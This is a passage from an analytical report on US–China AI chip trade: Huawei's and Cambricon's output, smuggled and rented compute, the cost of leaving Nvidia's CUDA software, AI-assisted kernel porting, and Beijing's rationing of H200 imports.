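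Cambricon adds a little more. It aims to ship about 500,000 chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its advanced Siyuan 590 and 690 models, according to the market research firm TrendForce. JP Morgan expected it to get only 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC, 3DTested reported. McGuire estimates that the 590 has 80 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's 2020 A100, so it has about a quarter of the performance of an H100. Even if all 500,000 chips matched the 590, they would add only about 14 per cent to Huawei's total. The newer 690 could raise that figure.

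### Is there any spare capacity?

The Chinese companies' growing market share does not show that China no longer needs imports, because market share measures who sells the chips, not whether customers get enough of them. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate sales for AI servers. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* put the eventual Chinese share at 90 per cent. With Nvidia almost absent, Chinese companies could reach that share while the market is still badly short of chips.

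Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Colossus 2 must therefore hold more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei is likely to make in all of 2026.

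The years when Nvidia sold the H20 offer an imperfect test of whether exported chips replace Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that Nvidia made a million H20s in 2024. Huawei shipped half a million Ascends that year, so it still had customers despite the competition. It shipped about 300,000 more in 2025, when H20 sales stopped for much of the year. Some of that increase may have come from Nvidia's lost orders, since Huawei could quickly assemble chips from the dies it had in stock. But its stock and expansion plans already suggested that shipments would rise, so nobody can say how many Ascends it would have sold if the H20 had still been available.

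The H20s also added less processing power than one might expect from their number. Epoch AI estimates that all of China's H20 imports, worth nearly $18 billion, provided as much processing power as about 220,000 H100s. This estimate understates their usefulness for inference, because they have fast memory.

Beijing can limit how far imports replace Chinese chips. It approves H200 imports case by case, so it can let them in where Huawei has nothing to offer and refuse them elsewhere. The Institute for Progress expected Beijing to protect Chinese chipmakers by telling state buyers what to purchase and keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. If Beijing admitted them while buyers were still waiting for Huawei chips, most would add to China's compute.

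This could change by the end of the decade. CXMT is expanding quickly, and Epoch AI worked out an optimistic case in which China uses eighteen times as many wafers for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. An order for 3 million H200s, the quantity McGuire considered, would exceed Huawei's entire output today but would be at most a quarter of its 2030 output in that case. Nvidia could then win many orders that would otherwise go to Huawei without adding much to China's total supply, unless Chinese demand had grown just as fast.

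Demand probably will grow that fast. Huawei would have to roughly double its output each year to get from 880,000 to between 12 and 18 million in four years. The computing needs of the largest models have been growing even faster. A country's total demand may not grow as fast as those needs, but Chinese companies could easily remain short of chips even if Huawei kept up that pace.

### Smuggled and rented compute

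Production figures leave out much of what Chinese companies use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that buyers in China had obtained smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, also with a very wide range.

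Smuggling and older purchases have given China more AI compute than its own factories' output would provide. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The United States therefore has about 7 times as much as China, far below the 21 to 49 times that the Institute for Progress calculated for new production without imports. The American lead looks larger when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates, excluding smuggled chips, that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of leading AI compute at the end of 2025.

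Neither count includes the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them and estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of that is Chinese chips and rented ones. A second ChinaTalk analysis started from what Chinese companies seem to need and reached almost the same total. Its author did not know the first result, but admits that the method involves a lot of guesswork.

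Epoch AI's figures imply that roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents were in China at the end of 2025. Subtracting that from ChinaTalk's total leaves about 900,000 for rented compute, as much as Huawei will make this year. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups used different methods. Better figures are hard to find because, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes, cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Large American providers hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, so 900,000 would be less than 6 per cent of their total.

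An exported H200 may therefore replace a smuggled or rented chip rather than a Huawei chip. Epoch AI noted that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025. To the extent that legal sales replace smuggled or rented chips, they neither add to China's compute nor take business from Chinese chipmakers. While Chinese companies can still rent Blackwell chips, which are much faster, they are less likely to replace them with H200s.

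The remote-access rule of November 2026 may take that choice away. If overseas data centres have to refuse Chinese customers from February 2027, those customers will look for chips at home, where Huawei has a waiting list. H200s sold to them would then make up for some of the compute they lost.

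## How hard is it to leave Nvidia's software?

Even if Huawei could fill every order, a Chinese company that has built its software on CUDA would have to spend time and money to switch to Huawei's chips. The case for selling depends on how much. If switching takes a lot of either, companies that buy Nvidia's chips today will stay with Nvidia after Huawei's chips have caught up. Otherwise, they will stay only while Nvidia's chips are the better buy.

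Lock-in is separate from chip quality. A start-up with no CUDA code to replace would still choose the faster, more reliable chip. Selling more Nvidia chips in China can increase lock-in there, but it doesn't help keep Nvidia's chips better than Huawei's.

### What a developer has to redo

Much of the work of switching is in the kernels, the short routines that do the heavy arithmetic on the chip. The programmer decides how to cut a calculation into blocks, which numbers to keep in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits, and when to fetch the rest. The best choices differ from chip to chip. Each core of an Nvidia GPU can both multiply grids of numbers and do other arithmetic, but Huawei's Ascend chips have separate cores for the two jobs, so a programmer often has to divide the work differently.

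In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), Bryan Shan and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis tested an Ascend 950PR with 28 cores for multiplying matrices and 56 for other work. In one memory test, 56 blocks of work took 182 nanoseconds and 64 blocks took 391, apparently because the last eight had to wait for a free core. A kernel tuned for a chip with more cores could easily lose half its speed this way. Huawei has also produced many versions of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only some of its dies and memory stacks reach the intended performance. Code tuned for one version may be slow on another.

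Developers also have to rework the communication between chips. At one byte per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights takes up 1,600 gigabytes, which requires at least 13 Ascend 910Cs. The chips have to exchange results for every word fragment the model processes. On Nvidia's chips, the NCCL library manages these exchanges over Nvidia's own links. Huawei's library and links are different, so engineers have to retime the exchanges to keep chips from sitting idle.

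Engineers then have to find the mistakes. Chips from different makers round numbers slightly differently, so their results rarely match exactly, and engineers have to decide which differences matter. For inference, they can send the same requests to the old and new systems and compare the answers within hours. During training, small errors can build up for days before anyone notices that the model has stopped improving. Inference is therefore easier to check, which is one reason to move it first.

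Switching platforms also makes some of what a company's engineers know less useful. Someone who has spent ten years on CUDA knows which tool will show why a kernel is slow and which error messages to ignore. On a new platform, that person works more slowly for months, and the lost time is hard to budget for.

### Frameworks, compilers and CANN

Companies that write little low-level code avoid most of this. AMD (2026), which wants to win over Nvidia's customers, promises "zero code changes" to those that use only modern frameworks such as PyTorch, though this promise does not cover testing. Companies with custom add-ons need small changes, such as replacing a CUDA library with an open-source equivalent. Those with their own kernels can convert them in stages using HIP, a programming system that AMD modelled on CUDA.

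Newer compilers also help with kernels. In languages such as OpenAI's Triton, the programmer describes a calculation in blocks and the compiler works out many of the details for each chip. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Huang that OpenAI uses Triton even though the company runs mostly on Nvidia's GPUs, and that Triton can also compile programs for other chips. Huang replied that Nvidia contributed much of the Triton code that targets its chips. That code helps Nvidia's chips run Triton programs well, but it doesn't stop programmers from running those programs on other chips.

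Huawei's CANN has its own kernel language, tuned libraries and an adapter for PyTorch. Converting CUDA kernels to CANN takes more thought than converting them to HIP, which is a near-copy of CUDA. DeepSeek has been doing much of that work. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend support for several of its software tools, including DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices, and DeepEP, which moves data between chips. Shan and Patel describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies the chips and basic software, and DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineers to make them run well. They consider Huawei's ecosystem already mature.

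On 1 December DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Ascend chips. According to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, developers had tuned most such software for CUDA, so adapting it to Ascend was slow and brought little reward. Until now each company had to do much of that work itself. Companies that leave CUDA after DeepSeek can start from its code and will have less of it to do.

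### AI systems that port code

AI systems are well suited to writing kernels because a computer can automatically check whether a kernel gives the right answer and measure how fast it runs. The system can keep trying until the new kernel is both correct and fast. Dwarkesh Patel raised the possibility of using AI this way with Huang in April 2026, and by that summer Anthropic was doing it.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reported that Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing, the first stage of inference, working on AMD's MI355X chip for one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic told investors in a presentation that the usual method takes 6 to 12 months, according to Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), which adds that such projects normally occupy dozens of engineers. Claude wrote or converted nearly all the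 kernels. According to a note in the presentation, the result did not cover training, the rest of inference or every improvement in speed.

At an AMD conference in July, Tom Brown, an Anthropic executive, had given a more sweeping account of what seems to be the same work. According to Li's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, Brown said that the team had expected a big project, but that one engineer left Claude running over a weekend and on Monday had a working model that was still getting faster.

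Anthropic had reasons to make this sound impressive. It was about to sell shares, it markets Claude as a programmer, and AMD had pledged to invest up to $5 billion in it, according to Evertiq's *Anthropic to deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD Instinct MI450 chips* (2026). But Anthropic's plan to install 2 gigawatts of AMD chips suggests that it does expect to move its software cheaply.

More controlled tests show less dramatic results. *CASS* (2026) collected 60,000 matched pairs of Nvidia and AMD code and trained small specialised models to translate between them. The models converted CUDA to HIP correctly 88.2 per cent of the time, which would leave a company with 500 kernels about 60 to repair. Of the translated code, 85 per cent ran as fast as code written for AMD. Accuracy fell to 69.1 per cent for compiled machine instructions, which a company would need to translate if the original code were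 missing. The models still did much better than GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5, general models from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken.

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at AMD, says that fast kernels still require considerable low-level expertise. It presents tests that compare AI coding agents on the same tasks and hardware, and warns against relying on single successes, noting that most public evidence is "a cherry-picked demo on a single kernel". In one widely shared example, a programmer used Claude Code to convert CUDA code to AMD's platform in half an hour. Zuhair, in *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend*, thought the method might suit simple kernels but not complex ones.

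All these conversions went from Nvidia to AMD. A move to Huawei should be harder, because CANN resembles CUDA less and AI systems have had far less public Ascend code to learn from, though DeepSeek's releases add to it. Companies in China cannot buy Claude and would probably use Chinese models. If those models are still only about six months behind the best American ones, Chinese companies will soon have tools about as good as the one Anthropic used. Huang said that Nvidia also uses "a ton of AI" to write its kernels, so the same tools make Nvidia's chips faster, but they still reduce the work of switching away from them.

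### When moving pays for itself

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on chips, and a competing chip would do the same work for $900 million. Switching costs $300 million and saves $100 million a year, so it pays for itself in three years. Now suppose the government might cut the company off from its current supplier, and the company puts the expected cost at $100 million a year, for example a 10 per cent chance each year of losing $1 billion. Switching is then worth $200 million a year and pays for itself in eighteen months. These figures, and those in the table, are illustrative.

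| Situation | Yearly gain from moving | Cost of moving | Time to pay back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chip is 10 per cent cheaper | $100 million | $300 million | 3 years |
| Same price gap, supplier may be cut off | $200 million | $300 million | 18 months |
| Same price gap and cut-off risk, AI does two-thirds of the porting | $200 million | $100 million | 6 months |
| Rival chip is 10 per cent dearer, supplier may be cut off | None | $300 million | Never |

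An American buyer could realistically save about 10 per cent by leaving Nvidia. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that rival chips could be much worse than Nvidia's and still sell, because Nvidia keeps about 70 per cent of its price as gross margin. Huang answered that the companies that help customers design their own chips keep 65 per cent, and asked, "What are you really saving?" If both chips cost $30 to make, those margins would put Nvidia's price at $100 and the alternative's at about $86, a saving of 14 per cent. For a customer buying $1 billion of chips a year, that would pay back the $300 million in just over two years, so by Huang's own figures a large customer has a good reason to switch.

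The cost of moving off Nvidia's software depends much more on how much code a company has than on how many chips it buys, so large buyers recover it sooner. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If moving cut that bill by 10 per cent, Anthropic would recover a moving cost of $300 million in about two months.

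Chinese companies have less to gain on price from leaving Nvidia. Even after the American duty, an H200 does about 17 per cent more work per dollar than an Ascend 910C, so work that costs $1 billion on H200s would cost $1.17 billion on 910Cs. A company that would lose $1 billion if it were cut off from Nvidia could save money by moving only if it thought the chance of a cut-off was above 17 per cent a year. After the halts of April 2025 and November 2026, many buyers would probably think the chance is at least that high.

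A company can also pay to convert its software in advance and keep buying Nvidia's chips for as long as it can get them. Nvidia could then no longer count on keeping it as a customer.

### American laboratories on other chips

Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, AI chips it designed. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, matching each job to the chip that suits it best. CNAS points out that both laboratories once depended on Nvidia, and argues that if they could move without a government telling them to, Chinese laboratories with strong official encouragement probably can too.

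Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said that OpenAI still relies overwhelmingly on Nvidia, despite its deals with AMD and its plans for its own chip. He is right that few laboratories have moved, but Google and Anthropic are two of the three leading American developers, and a few companies of that size buy a large share of all AI chips. Anthropic's deal with AMD also gives it a fourth kind of chip, which suggests that adding each one was manageable.

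The comparison with China is weaker than CNAS suggests. Google had worked on TPUs and their software for years before Anthropic used them, and TSMC manufactures chips for both Google and Amazon. A Chinese laboratory that moves to Huawei's Ascend gets a slower chip and less widely tested software. The American examples show that a large laboratory can leave CUDA when it has a good alternative, but Huawei's chips are not yet as good an alternative as TPUs.

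### What Chinese models were trained and served on

DeepSeek already serves customers on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes the software DeepSeek published as the code that runs its own service. This doesn't show how much of that service runs on Ascend, or what Alibaba uses to serve its Qwen models.

Chinese chips are further behind in training than in inference. Technopolis News reported in November 2026 that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Feng (2026) found in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training.

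A team led by Huawei had partial success using a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that, according to the Shenzhen government, the team adjusted all 1.6 trillion weights of a DeepSeek model. Adjusting every weight is a serious test of the links between chips, because the model is spread over many of them. But the cluster had only about 1 per cent of the processing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, and post-training usually takes far less computing than the first stage.

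The next test of whether DeepSeek can leave Nvidia will be its V5 model. STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported on 3 November that DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware. If DeepSeek releases a leading model on that schedule, it will have moved its hardest work off Nvidia within about two years of reportedly failing to do so in 2025. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

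DeepSeek's 2025 failure is weaker evidence of lock-in than it seems. The unstable chips and slow links that reportedly delayed DeepSeek were faults in Huawei's hardware, and they would also have delayed a team that had never used CUDA. The software complaint, too, was partly about CANN's quality rather than the work of replacing old code. Nvidia had the better product, but selling more H20s in China would not have stopped Huawei from improving its own product.

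### Cars, phones and processors

Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang why chips would tie China to America when cars and phones had not. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, yet Chinese companies now dominate the electric car and smartphone markets. Huang answered that drivers can change brands easily, but computing platforms such as x86 (used in Intel and AMD processors) and ARM (used in nearly all phones) are hard to replace.

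Huang is right about cars, because a Tesla owner has no software to rewrite. But the comparison still shows that a popular import doesn't necessarily stop local companies from learning to compete. The iPhone is closer to Nvidia's case, because its owners buy apps that work only on Apple's system. Those apps tie people to the iPhone less in China than elsewhere, because people there do so much through WeChat, an app for messages, payments and shopping that also works on other phones. Similarly, PyTorch can let AI developers run much the same program on different chips.

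The history of x86 and ARM only partly supports Huang. Intel spent billions trying to get x86 into phones and gave up in 2016, partly because app developers had already built for ARM. Yet Apple began moving its Mac computers from Intel's processors to its own ARM designs in 2020 and finished in about three years. Apple controlled the machines, the operating system and the programming tools, and it supplied software that translated old programs. Intel needed thousands of independent companies to change their apps, and few had a reason to.

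A large AI laboratory is in Apple's position. It owns its code, chooses its data centres and runs a small number of models, and its users never notice which chips those models run on. Independent developers who write CUDA software for other people's machines are more like the phone app companies, so Huang's comparison fits them much better.

### Who is locked in?

CUDA does not keep large laboratories on Nvidia chips for long. They spend so much on chips that even a modest saving covers the cost of switching, and they can hire the engineers to do it. Switching is harder for training than for inference, but the American examples suggest that good alternative chips would make laboratories less dependent on CUDA for training too. For Chinese laboratories, Huawei's limited output and weaker hardware are now bigger obstacles than existing CUDA code.

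Small developers vary widely in how much they depend on CUDA. A start-up that pays to use someone else's model has no CUDA code, and one that works only in PyTorch has very little. Neither is likely to choose Huawei while few others do, but both can switch once their cloud company offers it. Switching is hardest for universities and mid-sized companies that have many kernels of their own and few specialists. If such a company spends $5 million a year on chips and could save 10 per cent by switching, it would take five years to recover a $2.5 million conversion cost, by which time those chips would be nearly worn out or obsolete.

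Customers who buy relatively few chips are therefore the most locked in. Their loyalty helps Nvidia because they write libraries that larger companies later use and train students whom those companies later hire. But it takes little business from Huawei, and published code and AI porting tools will probably reduce the work of switching more for these customers than for anyone else.

Inference is the work that developers can most easily move off CUDA, which also weakens the argument for selling China an inference chip such as the H20. A better training chip would tie developers more closely to CUDA but would also do more to help their AI development.

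Huang conceded to Dwarkesh Patel that the controls had already "forced all of their AI ecosystem to focus on their internal architectures", though he thought it was not too late to compete. Chinese companies that have paid to support Ascend cannot recover that money by returning to Nvidia. They still have to update their Ascend code for each new model, and a plentiful supply of Nvidia's chips might persuade some of them to stop. But they would have to trust that supply to last. DeepSeek is also now giving its Ascend code away, so others can maintain it if some companies stop.

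## Will China accept dependence on American chips?

Nvidia can tie Chinese developers to its technology only if Beijing lets them buy its chips. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. Eleven months later about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, because the Chinese government would not let them into the mainland in large numbers. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and Chinese officials, editors and engineers had argued for a year over whether China should accept them.

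### The argument inside China

Angela Wang and Isabella Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed state media and commentary close to Chinese policymakers for the Emerging Technology Observatory. Writers who favour buying H200s think Chinese companies have the engineers and products they need but too few fast chips, which slows model training and limits how many people can use their models. In July 2025 even People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran an interview acknowledging that the Nvidia chip then on sale to China could not train models with a trillion weights.

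In December 2025, Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?* collected more practical arguments for buying American chips from people in the industry. A representative of a Chinese cloud company said that Chinese chips had only matched the H20, and that cloud companies had paid a premium even for those. A semiconductor consultant estimated that cloud companies needed at least 4 million GPUs, while Cambricon had shipped 70,000 to 80,000 chips that year. An analyst at a chip-design firm said that companies could use the H200 immediately because much existing code was written for Hopper chips.

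Opponents of buying worry most about losing the supply again. They point to April 2025, when Washington stopped H20 sales without warning, exposing Chinese companies that had planned around the chip. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in December that temporarily loosening restrictions could not repair the trust that such reversals had destroyed. Xiang Ligang, a prominent telecommunications commentator, said that the United States could approve sales today and ban them tomorrow.

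Opponents also fear that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies need orders and practical experience. Caixin's *Beijing’s H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) warned that the H200 would squeeze Cambricon and Moore Threads, another Chinese chip designer, as they were gaining ground. The consultant thought Chinese chipmakers could still grow in the short term with the H200 on sale, because they supplied so little of what cloud companies needed, but he expected reliance on Nvidia to deepen later.

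Opponents also object that Washington might be able to track foreign chips or switch them off. Finally, People's Daily warned in the July interview that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in its customers, and called for Chinese programming tools to replace it.

These opponents accept Lutnick and Huang's argument for selling, that a company which builds on Nvidia's chips will find it hard to switch, and conclude that China should buy as few as it can. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the party tabloid Global Times, called the H200 offer a "strategy in plain sight" to keep Chinese companies dependent and make China less determined to develop its own chips. He would accept limited purchases if each order sped up China's own technological progress.

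The cloud company's representative rejected this reasoning. He said China once imported all its computers and eventually made them itself. Americans who oppose chip sales argue similarly that buying Nvidia's chips now will not stop China from replacing them. In both countries, some government advisers think sales would create lasting dependence, while some companies or critics doubt it.

### How Beijing limited the H20

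Beijing showed little enthusiasm when Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025. Lutnick had said the sales were part of a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that Washington had acted on its own initiative, according to the translation in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (Wang, 2025). The ministry also complained that the United States had issued guidance in May against Huawei's Ascend chips. From Beijing's point of view, Washington was offering China a weakened American chip while discouraging customers from using Chinese ones.

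On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider monitor or control the chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translated the notice and explained that a summons is not itself a penalty. The likely fine for a company was at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. But after the American memory maker Micron failed a formal security review by the same regulator in 2023, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products, and many other companies became wary of them.

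The notice cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American experts who considered Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature, but it gave no example of a backdoor in an H20. A bill before Congress would have required location tracking in advanced chips. One of its supporters, Representative Bill Foster, also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Ma and Wu's Global Times article *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少*. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but a Chinese security researcher told Global Times that outsiders could not quickly check the denial because most of the chip's design and its essential software are secret.

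The American proposals made China's suspicion reasonable even without evidence of a backdoor. They also complicate limited sales, because every feature that helps officials in Washington track exported chips and their users gives Beijing another reason to keep the chips away from sensitive work.

The day after the summons, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded proof that the chips were secure. News organisations around the world attributed it to People's Daily, but the China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, found that it had appeared only on the paper's WeChat account. A young commentator wrote it in a chatty style, without the title the paper uses for statements of the leadership's views. The post was official pressure on Nvidia, but it was weaker evidence of a settled policy than the headlines suggested.

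In August the regulator privately told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop new H20 orders until it had completed a security review, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Lutnick's remark about addiction, which recalled the opium that foreign traders once sold in China, had reportedly insulted Chinese leaders. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials discouraged H20s most strongly for government and security work. In September, China barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips.

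### How it rationed the H200

The H200 was harder to refuse than the H20 because it was a much better chip. Within days of Trump's announcement in December 2025, the NDRC and the industry ministry called in Alibaba and other companies to ask how many H200s they needed. Geopolitechs reported that officials would regard any purchases as a temporary way to ease the shortage of training chips, and might tie each company's quota to the number of Chinese chips it bought. They planned to give their decision as "window guidance", private instructions with no published rule. Because Beijing works this way, most accounts of its policy come from unnamed officials and executives.

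That same week David Sacks, who had backed the sales, acknowledged that Beijing had understood the American strategy. According to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), he said "They're rejecting our chips" and was no longer sure the approach would work.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, nearly three times Nvidia's stock, at about $27,000 each (TradingPedia, 2026). The orders would have been worth about $54 billion, close to the $50 billion a year at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had valued the Chinese market. But in January 2026 customs officers told import agents that the H200 could not enter China, and other officials instructed companies not to buy it unless necessary. One person briefed on the instructions called them "basically a ban for now" (The Standard, *Chinas customs agents told Nvidias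 H200 chips are not permitted sources say*).

Later that month, while Huang was visiting China, the government gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total. The government was still deciding on the conditions, and one source said they were so restrictive that the companies were not placing orders, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*.

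Washington caused some of the delay in early 2026. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reported that in February Nvidia had still not accepted American terms for a sale to ByteDance, including checks to keep the chips from China's military. Beijing was the main obstacle from May, by which time the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy. Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips at that point, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

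In July China eased its position, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of American chips if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, quoted analysts who saw this as a "middle-ground solution" to relieve the shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers improved their products. Officials also worried that Chinese developers would fall behind American models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*.

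The first deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what their American licences allowed. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that regulators suggested keeping the rest in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. But Hong Kong is short of data centres and electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the computers. The mainland has spare power and buildings, so Beijing was keeping the chips away from the resources needed to run them.

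By November, several more internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) described the stockpile Beijing was still holding back. Later that month, Nvidia itself stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

### Why companies wanted chips that the state held back

The stored H200s would have raised the AI compute in China at the end of 2025 by almost a third. High prices suggest that companies would have gained a lot from them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier, AsiaOne reports. That is more than $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, compared with the $27,000 that companies had expected to pay for each chip. Such prices are hard to reconcile with Xiang's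 claim that China had no shortage after it stopped buying H20s. But his prediction that China would admit only a tiny number of H200s has been right so far.

A company that uses Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's better H200 bears the whole cost itself, but other companies share the benefits. When its engineers find a fault in Huawei's software, every later user gains. Suppose that using Huawei's chips costs a company $10 million more than using Nvidia's, but improves the software enough to save ten companies, including itself, $2 million each. The company would lose $8 million by choosing Huawei, so it will choose Nvidia, even though the ten companies together would gain $10 million if it chose Huawei. It can therefore be reasonable for each company to ask for H200s and for the government to tell them all to use fewer.

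The Chinese government also has to consider what would happen if Washington cut off chip supplies to the whole country. A company that runs short can rent computing power from a competitor, unless every competitor is short too. In a crisis over Taiwan or trade, American negotiators could threaten a cut-off to pressure the Chinese government, a risk that a company choosing its chips has little reason to consider.

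Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports do little for its sales this year, but they may change who its customers are. According to the consultant in Geopolitechs' survey, sales of Huawei's Ascend chips had relied heavily on a government programme to replace foreign technology, and no cloud company treated Chinese chips as its main choice. A shortage of H200s gives ByteDance and Alibaba a reason to test Ascend seriously. It also gives Chinese chipmakers some assurance that they will have customers when they expand.

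Beijing may also have been bargaining with Washington. The chip-design analyst expected it to approve more H200s if relations improved and fewer if they worsened. That could explain when officials loosened or tightened the limits, but they had treated Chinese chips as the long-term aim from the start.

### Rationed imports

Chinese chips are further behind in training than in inference, and Beijing's limits on American chips reflect that difference. AsiaOne reports that officials offered companies H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, or 5 per cent of what one consultant thought China's cloud companies needed. Huawei and its Chinese competitors could then supply most of the market, including inference, where demand grows with the number of users.

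A quota tied to purchases of Chinese chips would protect domestic chipmakers further. If the Chinese government required companies to buy two Chinese chips for every H200, a company that ordered 10,000 H200s would also have to buy 20,000 Chinese chips. Nvidia's sales would then bring Huawei business, provided that Huawei could make enough chips, rather than take business from it as American supporters of sales expect.

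Rationing also changes who depends on CUDA. The permits have gone to the largest companies, which are the least locked in to CUDA, while the universities and mid-sized companies that are most locked in have little chance of getting one. They may still rent Nvidia's chips or use old ones, but Beijing is giving them no new reason to build on CUDA. Beijing can therefore admit the chips that help China's AI development most while avoiding much of the dependence that the American strategy was meant to create.

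Small imports are useful for training because a developer can train a capable model on a few thousand good chips in one place. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 Nvidia chips. But leading models now need far more computing power, and 10,000 H200s have less than 1 per cent of the processing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Rationing imports at this level has worked partly because Chinese companies could also train models on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. If the remote-access rule closes many of those data centres to them in February 2027, Beijing will have to admit more chips or accept slower progress.

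Beijing's control has other weak points. Some H200s have reached the mainland through intermediaries, and high prices will encourage more of that trade. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. The order is twice the number of AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, and its list price is over $35 billion. Because the cards run CUDA, they could keep a good deal of Chinese inference on Nvidia's software. But they may not be delivered, as happened with H200 orders.

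This is a serious problem for supporters of sales. A year after Trump's decision, American permission had not restored Nvidia's place in China, even though companies there had ordered huge numbers of its chips. China still depends on American chips, mainly for training, but that dependence survived the ban through old, smuggled and rented chips. Opponents of sales can take only limited comfort from Beijing's restraint, because Beijing could change its mind and quickly admit the stored chips, presumably when it needed them most.

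### Did Washington create the distrust?

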